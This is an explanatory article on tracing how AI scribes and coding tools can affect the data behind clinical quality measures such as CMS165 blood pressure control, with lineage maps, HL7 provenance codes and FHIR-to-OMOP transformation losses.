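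An AI-writable field is one that an AI tool can write to, though many of its entries may have been made without the tool. Suppose nurses file 1,000 blood pressures in a flowsheet row that an AI scribe can fill, accepting the scribe's drafts for 300 and typing the other 700. The element is AI-writable, and AI drafted 30 percent of its entries. If the hospital switches the scribe off on July 1, the element stops being AI-writable, but the 300 earlier entries may still count toward the year's score. Each label on the map therefore needs a start date and an end date.

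It is usually easier to establish whether an AI tool had access to a field than what the tool wrote there. An analyst can check the field's permissions and settings once, perhaps in a test copy of the EHR, but needs evidence about each entry to find out what the tool wrote. If no tool had access, none of the entries came from one, but access alone does not show that a tool wrote anything. Checking permissions also may not reveal every route, because clinicians can paste in text from AI scribes that have no account in the EHR. A field that receives such text is AI-writable too, because pasting is a form of copying.

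The HL7 transparency project started with individual record entries. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a project member, describes a spectrum of AI influence. AI-authored data comes entirely from AI. AI-recommended data is suggested by AI and approved by a person. AI-assisted data has a person as its primary author, with some help from AI. These grades describe AI's part in an entry rather than its access to a field, so fields with the same label can contain entries with different grades, or no grade.

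| Entry | Grade of the entry | Label of the element |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis that software accepted automatically | AI-authored | AI-writable |
| Blood pressure that a scribe drafted and a nurse filed | AI-recommended | AI-writable |
| Blood pressure that a nurse typed in the same flowsheet row | None | AI-writable |
| Diagnosis that a physician typed after a display-only tool suggested it | AI-assisted | AI-influenced |

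HL7 has had trouble turning the spectrum into codes. Its code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") does not show whether a clinician reviewed the AI's output, as HL7 acknowledged in the draft guide that went to ballot in January 2026. That draft included experimental codes, one of them for content that an AI system reported and a clinician then reviewed and asserted. HL7 has since removed those codes and made AIAST mandatory. Under the current text, a diagnosis that nobody checked gets the same code as one that a physician confirmed. The difference is recorded only if someone also creates a fuller provenance record, which is optional.

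The guide also uses "AI-influenced" in another sense, to mean any resource that AI produced or manipulated, in whole or in part. That includes a blood pressure that a scribe drafted, which is AI-writable on the map. It probably excludes a laboratory result that exists because of an AI-drafted order, since AI did not touch the result itself. An analyst who copies HL7's labels into a lineage map would mislabel both.

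### Changing a value and changing whether it exists

An AI tool can affect what an entry contains or whether there is an entry at all. Data engineers make a similar distinction between columns in a database. In OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet*, part of an open standard for lineage data, a link is direct if the output value derives from the input, and indirect if the input affects the output without supplying any of it. Filters are a common indirect influence. Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) explains that a filter can change which people a metric covers without appearing in the result.

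Database theory makes a related distinction between why-provenance and where-provenance. According to *Proof-of-Retention* (2026), why-provenance identifies the sets of input rows that are sufficient to produce an output row, while where-provenance connects the output's cells to the input's cells. Loosely, an order is part of the "why" of a laboratory result but not the "where", because the number comes from the analyzer.

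A database filter selects among existing rows, and lineage software can read it in the query. The comparison with an AI prompt is limited because the prompt may act before any row exists. If nobody takes a blood pressure because no prompt appeared, the database contains nothing to trace, and the analyst has to learn about the prompt from the people who set up the workflow.

AI can change a measure's score by influencing whether staff record a value, without changing any value itself. In the blood pressure measure, a patient with no recorded reading counts as "not controlled", according to guidance reproduced in *Controlling High Blood Pressure CMS165v13*, a help page from the EHR vendor DrChrono. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients with hypertension. At their latest reading, 130 were controlled and 50 were too high, while the other 20 have no reading. The rate is 130/200, or 65 percent. An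 AI tool then prompts staff to measure those 20 patients, and 12 turn out to be controlled. The rate rises to 142/200, or 71 percent, even though every reading is accurate and AI supplied none of them.

Such influence can also be one-sided. If a tool asks for a second reading only when the first is high, the second can lower the day's figures but cannot raise them, because the measure takes the lowest of each. Repeating a high reading is sensible care, and the new value may well be more accurate. Still, a clinic that repeats high readings will tend to score better than one that does not, even if their patients are equally healthy. The map should therefore note both the prompt and what triggers it.

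### Hard cases

A laboratory result that follows an AI prompt or an AI-drafted order is AI-influenced through its recording. The same kind of result can have a different label if it arrives by another route. In an HL7 example, a provider receives a PDF with the result of an HbA1c test, a measure of average blood sugar, and an AI tool reads the PDF and generates the Observation. The tool can misread a digit, so this result is AI-writable. If a hospital receives results both ways, the cautious label for the whole element is AI-writable, but a separate row for each route would be far more useful.

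Blood pressures from home monitors raise the same issue. ONC's *CMS-165 Controlling High Blood Pressure*, another help-desk exchange, explains that the device may transmit a reading directly, the patient may report it, or the clinician may read it off the device during a visit. A directly transmitted reading is independent as long as no AI tool decides who gets a monitor or which readings enter the chart. A reading from the same monitor is AI-writable if the patient reads it aloud and an AI scribe drafts the entry.

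Besides losing a digit, the transcript may omit the device used for a home reading, because a patient who says "132 over 78 at home" may not mention it. The measure does not accept home readings taken with a manual cuff and stethoscope. Oregon Health Authority's *2026 Controlling High Blood Pressure* (2025) repeats the official guidance that the clinician must judge whether the device is acceptable and the reading accurate before documenting it. If a nurse files the draft without asking about the device, an ineligible reading may be counted in the score.

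A depression questionnaire that a patient completes with a chatbot could have any of the three labels. The PHQ-9, a common one, has nine items, each scored from 0 to 3 according to how often a symptom occurs. If the chatbot shows the standard questions to every patient and stores the option the patient taps, it works like an electronic form and the answers are independent. The score is AI-influenced if an AI tool decides which patients receive the questions, which affects whether there is a score, or rewords the questions, which may affect the answers. But if the patient replies "most days, I suppose" and the model has to choose between "more than half the days" (2 points) and "nearly every day" (3 points), both the item and the total score are AI-writable. A model that always chose the higher option, or always the lower one, could shift the total by nine points across the nine items.

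A diagnosis typed by a doctor who has seen an AI suggestion is harder to classify, because any influence from the AI passes through the doctor's thinking. If the tool only displays suggestions, the element is AI-influenced. If the doctor could have accepted the suggestion with a click, the element is AI-writable, even if the doctor typed the diagnosis instead. This boundary is partly a convention. A doctor who types the suggested code without thinking adds no more judgment than one who clicks, but only the click lets the tool put its own output in the field.

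Usually, nobody can tell whether the doctor would have made the same diagnosis without the AI's suggestion. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which tracks how content spreads through AI agents, passes a label from earlier content to later content only when the earlier content causally contributes to the later. That test is reasonable for software that researchers can observe step by step, but a hospital cannot apply it to a doctor's thinking. The map therefore requires only that the suggestion could have affected the diagnosis. *PROV-DM*, a general provenance standard from the web standards body W3C, likewise defines influence as a "capacity" to have an effect.

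HL7's guide includes a similar case, in which an AI system analyzes a patient's laboratory results before an appointment. The record does not keep the analysis, but the clinician's report carries the AI label, and its provenance record names both the clinician and the AI system. This works because the software that produces the report has information that AI was involved. The guide relies on that software to declare AI involvement and does not cover how to detect it. If a doctor reads an AI suggestion in one program and types the diagnosis in another, the second program may have no information about AI involvement to declare.

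A date of death from a state registry is one of the safer data elements to label independent, because a tool in the hospital cannot alter the registry's date. Under the graph's definition, AI involvement in the patient's treatment doesn't affect the label. But the hospital must match the registry's record to the right chart. If an AI tool does the matching, the date in the chart becomes AI-influenced, because the tool determines which chart receives it. A wrong match could record a living patient as dead, even if the date is correct for someone else.

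The last case is a missing entry. A physician examines a patient's feet and describes the result aloud, but the scribe leaves it out and nobody notices. No resource exists to carry an AI label, and there is no entry to grade as authored, recommended or assisted. The map can still cover this case because it labels data elements rather than individual entries. The foot exam field is AI-writable, so a blank in that field should be treated with as much suspicion as a recorded value.

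An AI tool caused a blank field only if someone would have filled it in without the tool. That is the case when a physician who used to type the foot exam now leaves it to an AI scribe and the scribe omits it, but not when the physician never recorded foot exams. To find blanks caused by the tool, a hospital would have to compare charts with recordings of visits, or at least check whether a field was blank more often after the tool was introduced.

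### When almost everything counts as influenced

A critic could object that "AI-influenced" will soon cover almost every element, and so won't help anyone decide what to check. If an AI tool schedules appointments, its output affects when many visits take place, and therefore everything that staff record during them. The meaning of "AI" can also be stretched. HL7's guide includes "any computer-based logic that touches health data" in a way that might affect confidence in that data. The definition of AIAST in HL7's *ValueSet ProvenanceVS* gives clinical decision support and algorithms as examples. An automatic cuff uses an algorithm to estimate blood pressure, so on this reading even the monitor in the earlier example is an AI tool.

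Computer security researchers are familiar with this problem because they also label data and pass the labels on to whatever the data helps produce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a "label explosion" in which every piece of data ends up with every label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) says that giving a model's response the labels of all its inputs is sound but may be too conservative.

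Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how sensitivity labels spread in simulated teams of AI agents. Each task consisted of tool calls that depended on one another, and some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label. An agent that received labeled data kept the label permanently and passed it on. The researchers counted the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it. In one test, with 20 calls per task of which 4 were sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Confining the sensitive calls to particular agents reduced the spread, but even the best arrangement could not stop it. They conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

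The max rule for derived elements works the same way, so some of these lessons probably carry over. A warehouse table that combines many fields resembles the central agent, because if an analyst labels the whole table, one AI-writable column causes all the others to be labeled AI-writable too. Labeling each column separately avoids this. Limiting a tool to the fields it needs should also help. Removing labels is harder. A second measurement with an independent device could justify trusting a particular blood pressure reading, but the field would remain AI-writable for the next patient.

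Defenders of the label can reply that the map should always pair it with the kind of influence (on the value, on its recording or on both) and its route. W3C takes this approach in its provenance standard, which defines a general relation called "influence" but recommends using more specific ones, such as derivation or attribution. An entry for the HbA1c result might read "AI-influenced; recording only; scribe drafts order, physician signs, laboratory tests". An analyst can then set aside remote influences and look first at those that affect values.

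An influence that affects every data element needs only one entry on the map. OpenLineage recommends recording links that affect a whole dataset once, because listing every indirect link separately for each output field connects nearly every field to every other. A hospital can likewise list its AI scheduling tool in a note at the top of the map instead of in each row. The hospital should also state which software it counts as AI. Scribes, coding models and tools that select patients clearly belong on that list, but the cuff's built-in algorithm could reasonably be left off. A reading from the cuff may then carry HL7's AIAST code and still be marked independent on the map, so the hospital should show its definition of AI next to HL7's.

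With this reply, the label is still useful as a guide to what an analyst should investigate. It works best when the steps in the route are visible, such as when a tool drafts an order and a physician signs it. It works less well for the doctor who saw a suggestion, because the map can show that the route exists but not how often it changed a diagnosis. Some security researchers would use graded labels instead. *Ghost in the Agent* attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. A hospital could use graded labels too, but its numbers would be guesses until it had measured how often clinicians act differently because of a tool.

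The reply is much weaker when applied to labels on whole scores. Under the max rule, one AI-writable input among 15 makes the final rate AI-writable, so most rates in a hospital with a capable scribe will soon have that label. A list of the routes behind the rate is more informative than the label. Counting AI-influenced elements would also be misleading, because a measure with ten elements that depend slightly on appointment reminders may be less exposed than one with a single element that exists only when an AI tool prompts for it.

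## Finding and labelling the data elements of a measure: blood pressure control

To list the routes from record fields to a score, an analyst first has to find every data element in the measure's logic, because the measure's description can omit some. The description of Controlling High Blood Pressure (CMS165) covers age, a hypertension diagnosis and a blood pressure, but the measure's logic also searches for hospice orders, walking aids, dementia drugs and nursing home residence. Clinicians and accountable care organizations report this measure, and hospitals can map their inpatient measures in the same way.

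### The version for 2027

The version for 2027 is CMS165v15, and the eCQI Resource Center publishes its criteria beside those for earlier years. The initial population is patients who are 18 to 85 at the end of the year, had a visit during it, and have a diagnosis of essential hypertension (the common kind, with no single identified cause). The hypertension must have begun before the year and continued into it, or begun in its first six months. The denominator is the same group minus several exclusions, and there are no exceptions. Patients enter the numerator if their most recent blood pressure is below 140/90, and a higher score is better. The age, diagnosis, visit and blood pressure criteria are the same as for 2026, and the excluded conditions are the same but in a different order.

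Other revisions have made larger changes, including one to the frailty exclusion. Until 2024, an advanced illness counted toward this exclusion only if the patient had two outpatient encounters or one inpatient encounter for it. Since 2025, one diagnosis has been enough, so a single accepted code suggestion can now satisfy this criterion.

CMS can also amend a measure after publishing it. *New eCQM Addendum Process for Eligible Clinician and Hospital eCQMs* (2026) allows this when, for example, an error prevents accurate calculation, and commits CMS to publishing any addendum at least 90 days before the reporting period. The first addendum concerns CMS22v15, a screening measure for high blood pressure that is easy to confuse with CMS165. A lineage map should therefore record the measure's full version number and any addendum.

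The 2027 measures still use the older Quality Data Model, according to CMS's *Annual Update for the 2027 Reporting Period* (2025). NCQA, which developed CMS165, has also written a FHIR version, and HL7's *FHIR IG Statistics*, a catalog of FHIR specifications, reproduces that version's logic in full. The FHIR version is convenient for tracing because each data request specifies a resource type. But NCQA derived it from version 14 of the measure, so an analyst who uses it to build a map for 2027 should check each row against the version 15 files.

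### Collecting what the logic requests

CQL is organized into libraries, which are files of named definitions that can include other libraries. The analyst first gathers the measure's main library and everything it depends on, in the right versions. The main library of the FHIR version of CMS165 depends on nine others. Four contain clinical criteria for outpatient visits, hospice care, palliative care, and advanced illness with frailty. One collects patients' demographic details and insurance, and the rest contain helper functions. Many measures share these libraries, so an analyst who has mapped the hospice library can reuse much of that work for other measures.

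The second step is to compile the libraries. The translator turns CQL into the Expression Logical Model (ELM), which represents each definition as a tree of operations. It also connects references between libraries and reports an error if one is missing. A short program can then find every request for data in the trees, which is safer than searching the text by eye.

Those requests are called retrieves. A retrieve returns all of a patient's resources of one type, usually filtered by a value set. In CQL, `[Condition: "Essential Hypertension"]` returns the patient's diagnoses with a code from the Essential Hypertension value set. Some retrieves, such as the one for housing status, filter by a single code instead. The retrieve for blood pressure uses a profile, US Core's definition of a blood pressure record. This profile holds the systolic and diastolic figures as two components of one Observation,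 while the QDM makes them separate data elements.

A retrieve only gathers candidates. The logic around it then tests their attributes and dates, so the analyst has to add those fields to the list. For hypertension, one helper function checks the diagnosis's verification status, and another calculates the period from its onset to its end. The measure tests whether that period overlaps the first six months of the year. An AI tool that fills in only the onset date can therefore change which patients the measure includes, even if a physician chose the diagnosis code.

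FHIR servers can do most of this collection automatically through an operation called `$data-requirements`. The user names a measure and a measurement period. The server goes through the measure and its dependencies and returns a single Library resource that lists the data they need. HL7 recommends that servers merge overlapping requests. Two entries for CMS165 would look roughly like this, with names in place of the web addresses that identify the value set and the profile:

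```json
{
  "resourceType": "Library",
  "dataRequirement": [
    {
      "type": "Condition",
      "codeFilter": [
        { "path": "code", "valueSet": "Essential Hypertension" }
      ],
      "mustSupport": ["code"]
    },
    {
      "type": "Observation",
      "profile": ["US Core Blood Pressure"],
      "mustSupport": ["effective", "status", "component", "encounter"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `mustSupport` line lists the attributes the data source must supply. For blood pressure, these are the reading's time, status, systolic and diastolic values, and encounter. The line for hypertension lists only the code, although the logic also tests the verification status and dates, probably because those tests are inside helper functions. A sample for a Pap test in HL7's *Quality Measure Implementation Guide* is fuller, listing the code, value, status and time. Because the lists vary, an analyst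 should also read the helper functions.

The list may also be incomplete if it covers only the measure's main library. cqframework's *Draft dQM CMS Content Implementation Guide* (2025), which adapts the measure for a testing event in March 2026, publishes requirements for the main library alone. The nine entries include none for hospice, frailty, nursing homes or palliative care, because the logic for those is in the libraries that the main one includes. The main library names 10 value sets, while the full measure uses 30. A map based on the shorter list would leave out some of the exclusions that AI tools can most easily affect.

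For the QDM version, CMS maintains a readable equivalent, the Data Element Repository, which gives each data element's description, value set, type and attributes. CMS announced the 2027 edition in *Updated eCQM Data Element Repository (DERep) for CY2027 Reporting and Performance Periods* (2026). In *eCQM Data Element Repository (DERep)*, the eCQI Resource Center warns that the repository may omit attributes that the logic does not call directly, and tells implementers to treat the specification as the source of truth. The repository is a good place to start and a useful check on the compiled list.

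### What the list leaves out

The list does not show what each data element does in the measure. CMS165 uses inpatient encounters both to exclude patients whom a hospital discharged to hospice and to discard blood pressures taken during a hospital stay, but the published requirements merge these uses into one entry. To recover the roles, the analyst has to start from each population in the logic and follow its definitions down to the retrieves. An element that serves two populations should get two rows.

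Local code mappings are also missing. A clinic might have flowsheet rows called "BP", "BP standing" and "Home BP", and an analyst or vendor decided which of them to send out under the standard blood pressure codes. An AI scribe could fill an unmapped "Home BP" row all year without affecting the score, but if the row is mapped to the wrong code, the measure could count values it should exclude. The only way to find out how the rows are mapped is to inspect the EHR's mapping tables, preferably with the person who maintains them.

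A list of requirements also can't show which of several matching entries decided a patient's result. Suppose a patient has a hypertension diagnosis that a physician typed in 2019 and another that a coding tool suggested in March 2027. Either is sufficient, so removing the tool's entry would not change the result. For another patient, the tool's entry may be the only one. Both patients get the same row on the map. To tell them apart, the analyst needs the calculation engine's patient-level output, which may identify the records the engine used.

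### Building the map

The labels depend on which AI tools are in use, so this example assumes a clinic with one AI scribe. The scribe fills flowsheet rows for a nurse to file and suggests diagnosis and billing codes for the clinician to accept. It also drafts orders for drugs, tests and referrals, which the clinician signs. It cannot register patients, order equipment or write to the intake forms that patients complete. No other AI tool is connected to the chart, and staff do not paste in text from outside tools.

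**Hypertension diagnosis.** The diagnosis comes from the problem list or the visit diagnosis, and the FHIR version accepts either. This element is AI-writable because the clinician can accept a suggested code with a click. A diagnosis counts if its verification status is confirmed, unconfirmed, provisional or differential (one of several possibilities under consideration), or if it has no status. Clinicians at Irvine complained of drafts that presented suspected diseases as confirmed. That error doesn't affect this measure, because suspected hypertension also counts.

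The onset date needs its own note on the map. Suppose a man with long-standing hypertension joins the clinic in September 2027. The 2027 measure includes him if the scribe's suggestion gives the onset as 2019, the year he mentioned, but leaves him out if it gives the visit date, because his diagnosis then starts too late. Many clinicians would probably not notice the difference when they accept the code. The end date matters too, because a diagnosis without one counts as still active, according to the eCQI Resource Center.

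**Qualifying visit.** Seven value sets cover office visits, wellness visits, preventive visits by new and established patients, home health care, virtual encounters and telephone calls. The visit must have the status "finished". The usual sources are the visit record and the billing code the clinician chooses. The element is AI-writable because the scribe suggests that code. I expect little effect on the score, because one qualifying visit in the year is enough and most patients with hypertension who attend the clinic will have one. The suggested code could matter for patients who had no other qualifying visit that year, if it makes a phone call count as a telephone visit.

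**Blood pressure readings.** As in the earlier blood pressure example, the clinic needs one row for readings that a nurse files from the scribe's drafts (AI-writable) and another for readings that an automatic monitor sends straight to the chart (independent).

In the FHIR version, a reading counts only if its status is final, amended or corrected. A draft that the nurse has not filed should therefore have no effect, provided the EHR does not send it as final. Under the official guidance, ranges do not count, and systolic and diastolic pressure each need a distinct number. If a patient reports home readings "in the one-thirties over eighties" and a scribe enters 135/85, the record contains an invented value that is eligible for the measure.

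The logic does not check who took a reading or with what device, so the guidance's rule against home readings from a manual cuff depends on the person who files them. The logic does exclude readings from hospital stays and emergency visits, using the dates of those encounters and the type of encounter linked to each reading. This encounter data normally comes from registration, and the element is independent at this clinic.

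The two FHIR drafts differ in how they limit blood pressure readings by date. The logic collects readings through two branches and combines the results. In the draft dated June 2025, one branch has no date limit, so taken literally it could include a reading from outside the measurement year. cqframework's later draft adds the limit. An analyst who tested only the earlier draft might blame a scribe's timestamp for an error that came from the logic.

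**Hospice and palliative care.** Any of six kinds of record can exclude a patient for hospice care: a hospital discharge to hospice, a hospice encounter, a "yes" on a nursing home assessment, an order, a procedure or a diagnosis. The order and the diagnosis are AI-writable. The order is the most exposed of the six, because if the scribe drafts a hospice referral and the clinician signs it, the patient leaves the denominator even if the family later declines the service. The discharge record comes from the hospital's own staff and is independent here, although the hospital may have AI tools that the clinic doesn't know about. Similarly, a diagnosis, an encounter, a procedure or a particular questionnaire can exclude a patient for palliative care.

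**Kidney failure and pregnancy.** The written criteria mention end-stage renal disease, dialysis and kidney transplant, but the logic also accepts a diagnosis of stage 5 chronic kidney disease. All the kidney diagnoses are AI-writable, as is pregnancy. The scribe may draft a dialysis referral, but the dialysis unit performs and records the treatment, so the procedure is AI-influenced. Dialysis or a transplant counts if it took place at any time up to the end of the year, whereas a diagnosis must overlap the year. A pregnancy from 2024 left open on the problem list would still overlap 2027 and exclude the patient.

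**Frailty and advanced illness.** This exclusion has the most inputs. Patients aged 66 to 80 need evidence of frailty plus either an advanced illness or a dementia drug. For patients aged 81 to 85, the measure's upper age limit, frailty alone is enough. Evidence of frailty can be an equipment order, a record of equipment in use, a diagnosis, an encounter or a symptom. According to the eCQI Resource Center, the diagnoses include falls, pressure ulcers and needing help with care. Older patients and their families often mention these in passing, so a scribe that suggests codes from conversation may well include them.

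The FHIR version has a looser status rule for symptoms than for blood pressures, because it accepts preliminary symptoms. If the EHR exposes a scribe's unfiled draft as a preliminary symptom, the draft could exclude a patient from the measure before anyone has reviewed it. The clinic can ask the vendor whether its EHR does this, and can test it with a fictitious patient.

The advanced illnesses include heart failure, emphysema, dementia and metastatic cancer. As written, the logic requires the illness to start during the measurement year or the year before. For 2027, heart failure with an onset in 2019 would not count, but a new entry for the same illness, dated to a 2027 visit, would. The scribe's choice of onset date matters here too, but this time the recent date removes the patient from the measure.

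**Nursing home residence.** Patients aged 66 or older are excluded if their latest recorded housing status is nursing home residence. At this clinic, housing status comes from the intake form, so this data element is independent.

The finished map looks like this. The QDM names are in quotation marks, followed by the FHIR resource.

| Data element | Population | Usual source | AI path and reason | Label |
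|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth; Patient | Initial population, age-based exclusions | Registration | None known | Independent |
| Hypertension; "Diagnosis", Condition | Initial population | Problem list or visit diagnosis | Scribe suggests code and dates, clinician accepts | AI-writable |
| Qualifying visit; "Encounter, Performed", Encounter | Initial population | Visit record and billing code | Scribe suggests code, clinician accepts | AI-writable |
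| Blood pressure filed by a nurse; "Physical Exam, Performed", Observation | Numerator | Vital signs flowsheet | Scribe drafts value and time, nurse files | AI-writable |
| Blood pressure from a monitor; same types | Numerator | Device connection | None known | Independent |
| Hospital or emergency encounter; "Encounter, Performed", Encounter | Numerator, as a filter on readings | Registration | None known | Independent |
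| Hospice order; "Intervention, Order", ServiceRequest | Exclusion | Order entry | Scribe drafts order, clinician signs | AI-writable |
| Discharge to hospice; "Encounter, Performed", Encounter | Exclusion | Hospital discharge record | None known | Independent |
| Hospice or palliative care diagnosis; "Diagnosis", Condition | Exclusion | Problem list or visit diagnosis | Scribe suggests code, clinician accepts | AI-writable |
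| Kidney failure or pregnancy; "Diagnosis", Condition | Exclusion | Problem list or visit diagnosis | Scribe suggests code, clinician accepts | AI-writable |
| Dialysis; "Procedure, Performed", Procedure | Exclusion | Dialysis unit's record | Scribe drafts referral, but the unit treats and records | AI-influenced |
| Frailty or advanced illness; "Diagnosis", Condition | Exclusion | Problem list or visit diagnosis | Scribe suggests code and dates, clinician accepts | AI-writable |
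| Walking aid or similar; "Device, Order", DeviceRequest | Exclusion | Equipment order | Clinician reads drafted plan, then enters order by hand | AI-influenced |
| Dementia drug; "Medication, Active", MedicationRequest | Exclusion, ages 66 to 80 | Medication orders | Scribe drafts order, clinician signs | AI-writable |
| Housing status; "Assessment, Performed", Observation | Exclusion | Intake form | None known | Independent |

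A working map would also include rows for the rarer kinds of evidence, such as the palliative care questionnaire, and give the value set's version in each row, because value sets change often. For 2024, NCQA added ten codes to Essential Hypertension and removed one, and removed 21 from Frailty Symptom. A scribe that kept suggesting the same codes could have affected different patients from one year to the next. Sex, race, ethnicity and insurance accompany the results but are not used to calculate the rate, so a note at the top of the map is enough for them.

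Most of the AI-writable rows belong to exclusions. A clinic that audited only blood pressures would miss these rows, and the omission would matter most for patients in their early eighties, because a single frailty code can remove them from the denominator. Exclusion errors are also easy to overlook, since staff who work through lists of uncontrolled patients never see the excluded ones.

### Two measures with different numerators

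The same clinic's scribe would affect CMS2, the depression screening and follow-up measure, differently. CMS's *2027 Electronic Clinical Quality Measures for Eligible Clinicians* (2026) defines the measure's initial population as all patients aged 12 or over with a qualifying visit, so no diagnosis is needed to enter it. For a patient to count in the numerator, staff must record a screening with a standardized tool on the day of the visit or in the 14 days before. If the result is positive, they must also document a follow-up plan within two days after the visit, unless the patient is already receiving medication or other treatment for depression.

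If the scribe drafts a referral after a positive screening and the clinician signs it, the patient can meet the measure whether or not the appointment takes place. The measure is even more sensitive to the screening result, because a negative result satisfies it without any follow-up. A tool that changes a positive result to a negative one therefore raises the score, and a patient who needed help may not get it.

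CMS122 counts patients with diabetes whose blood sugar is poorly controlled, so a lower score is better. Its numerator includes patients whose latest HbA1c is above 9 percent. The laboratory normally supplies the HbA1c result, so an AI-drafted order for the test makes the result only AI-influenced. Patients with no result also count as poorly controlled, as with missing blood pressures, so testing more patients can improve the score without any change in their health.

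The scribe can affect CMS122 even though the measure uses a laboratory value. It can suggest a diabetes diagnosis, which determines who is in the denominator. The measure also accepts a glucose management indicator, an estimate of average blood sugar from a continuous glucose monitor. If a clinician reads that number aloud from a printout and the scribe enters it, this part of the numerator is also AI-writable.

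### A mapping of 120 measures to standard data

Mapping all of a clinic's reported measures in this detail would take a long time, but a broader mapping already exists. The health policy consultancy Leavitt Partners worked with NCQA and a group of organizations that implement digital measures on *Advancing Digital Quality Reporting Using Regulated Endpoints* (2026). The paper examines which CMS measures a provider could report using only USCDI version 3, the federal list of data that certified EHR software must make available through FHIR.

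They began with the 857 entries in CMS's measure inventory, which lists a measure separately for each program that uses it. They selected 120 of these, covering prevention measures and measures in CMS's core set, the Universal Foundation, across 13 programs for health systems and facilities. They then matched the written description of each numerator, denominator and exclusion to USCDI data elements. USCDI could fully support 49 of the 120 entries, or 41 percent. Adding ten data elements would raise that to 75, or 63 percent.

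The 49 entries represent only 21 different measures. Controlling High Blood Pressure accounts for five of the entries because several programs use it in more than one form. The percentages are therefore a better guide to how many reporting obligations standard data could meet than to the variety of care it could measure.

The supported measures include blood pressure control and diabetes control, but not depression screening. Supporting it would require a total score for the PHQ-9 questionnaire and a structured entry for follow-up actions, which Leavitt Partners describe as "entirely text" at present. That entry would make the measure easier to compute, but it would also add a field that AI scribes could fill, in the part of the measure that already depends most on documentation.

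The method is too coarse to replace a lineage map. The mapping used the descriptions of conventional quality measures instead of eCQM logic, on the grounds that most of the industry has not yet adopted the more detailed specifications. At that level of detail, "a diagnosis of essential hypertension" matches a USCDI problem entry, and the questions about onset dates and unconfirmed diagnoses do not arise. The consultancy suggests that some of the extra detail in eCQMs may be unnecessary. That may be true for calculating a score, but the dates are among the most important fields for tracing AI's effect on it.

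Leavitt Partners also state that they "did not consider data quality". Their coverage figures show whether a standard field exists, not whether clinicians fill it in, whether its values are right or who wrote them. They cite early tests in which organizations reported Medicare measures from standard FHIR data and found no material difference from traditional methods. CMS accepted those results for 2024. But both methods drew on what clinicians had recorded, so an invented blood pressure would have produced the same wrong result in both. The proposed next round of tests would add minimum scores for data quality and compare 15 to 20 measures in participants' own systems. A clinic could use the published mapping to fill in the standard name for each element, but it would still have to trace the source field and the AI path on its own.

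## From the record to the data warehouse and internal dashboards

The CMS165 map starts from fields in the live chart, but the analysts who calculate scores and build dashboards usually work from copies of the chart. Each copy holds less than the one before, and the copies often leave out information about who or what made an entry.

For example, at a visit on March 3, 2027, an AI scribe drafts a blood pressure of 144/86, taken at 10:05, and a nurse files it five minutes later. The scribe also suggests a diagnosis of essential hypertension with an onset in 2019, and the physician accepts it.

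### From the live database to the warehouse

UC Davis Health's *Standardized Data Pipeline* describes how data moves from the record to the warehouse at a health system that uses Epic. Clinicians work in Epic's live database, Chronicles. Every night, software copies data from Chronicles to Clarity, a relational database for detailed reports. Another nightly job reorganizes Clarity's data, along with data from other systems, into Caboodle, a warehouse that Epic provides for everyday operational analysis. Once a month, UC Davis Health also loads data from Clarity into a warehouse that follows OMOP, a common data model that lets researchers run the same query at many hospitals.

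On that schedule, the reading from March 3 reaches Clarity overnight and Caboodle soon afterwards, but it may not appear in the OMOP warehouse until April. For several weeks, two analysts who correctly look up the patient's latest blood pressure could get different answers.

Copies of the record shrink from about 30,000 tables in Clarity to 300 in Caboodle and 38 in Mount Sinai's own warehouse, which uses an extended form of OMOP, according to the New York health system's *Understanding EHR Data in MSDW* (2022). Mount Sinai says Clarity contains almost all the data from Chronicles "needed for reporting". Until recently, few reports needed to distinguish a typed value from one that an AI tool had drafted. Clarity is still the best copy to search for a value's author, but its contents vary between health systems. Penn Medicine's *Epic Clarity* puts that hospital system's version at just over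 18,000 tables. An analyst may have to go back to the live EHR to find the author.

### How transformations drop the author

HL7 publishes machine-readable maps for converting FHIR data to OMOP. Each line copies a field, and any field without a line is not converted, so the losses are easy to see. Hospitals that load OMOP from Clarity use their own code, but they have to fill the same columns.

If the EHR has attached HL7's AIAST label to the blood pressure reading, HL7's *StructureMap* for measurements does not copy the label. The map has a line for the performer, the person who took the reading, but none for labels or the device.

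| Selected columns | Reading | Time | Person | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: FHIR Observation | 144/86 | 10:05 | Nurse, as performer | AIAST label |
| After: OMOP measurement | 144 and 86, in two rows | 10:05 | Nurse, as provider | "EHR" |

The nurse's name is kept, but its meaning becomes less clear. According to HL7's *StructureDefinition Measurement definitions*, the provider may be whoever ordered the test or whoever recorded the result. The two numbers are kept only if the hospital adds its own step, because the published map has no line for the components where US Core stores them.

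The diagnosis loses more information. HL7's *StructureMap* for diagnoses copies the code, dates, clinical status and visit, but omits who recorded the diagnosis, who vouched for it, any AI label, and the verification status, which the logic of CMS165 tests. If a diagnosis has no onset date, the map uses the date it was recorded, although HL7's accompanying text warns that this substitution can bias an analysis. If the physician had accepted the hypertension diagnosis in September without an onset date, the warehouse would date the illness from September, and a score calculated there would leave the patient out of the measure.

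Mapping local codes to standard ones can remove a different clue. Perhaps the clinic created a separate flowsheet row for the scribe's readings:

| Standard codes | Scribe's reading | Typed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before: flowsheet row | "BP ambient" | "BP manual" |
| After: standard concept | Blood pressure | Blood pressure |

OMOP has "source value" columns for the original codes, and HL7's *Transformation Strategies & Best Practices* says that implementers must preserve those codes character for character. However, the published map for measurements fills that column with the time the result was released, and the map for diagnoses fills it with the code's display name. These are probably mistakes, but a hospital that ran the maps unchanged would lose the row name that identified the scribe.

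Removing duplicates merges entries with different histories. Suppose another physician had already typed the patient's hypertension into the chart in 2021:

| Duplicates | Diagnosis | Recorded | How it entered the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Essential hypertension | May 2021 | Physician typed it |
| Before | Essential hypertension | March 2027 | Physician accepted the scribe's suggestion |
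| After | Essential hypertension | March 2027 | Not stored |

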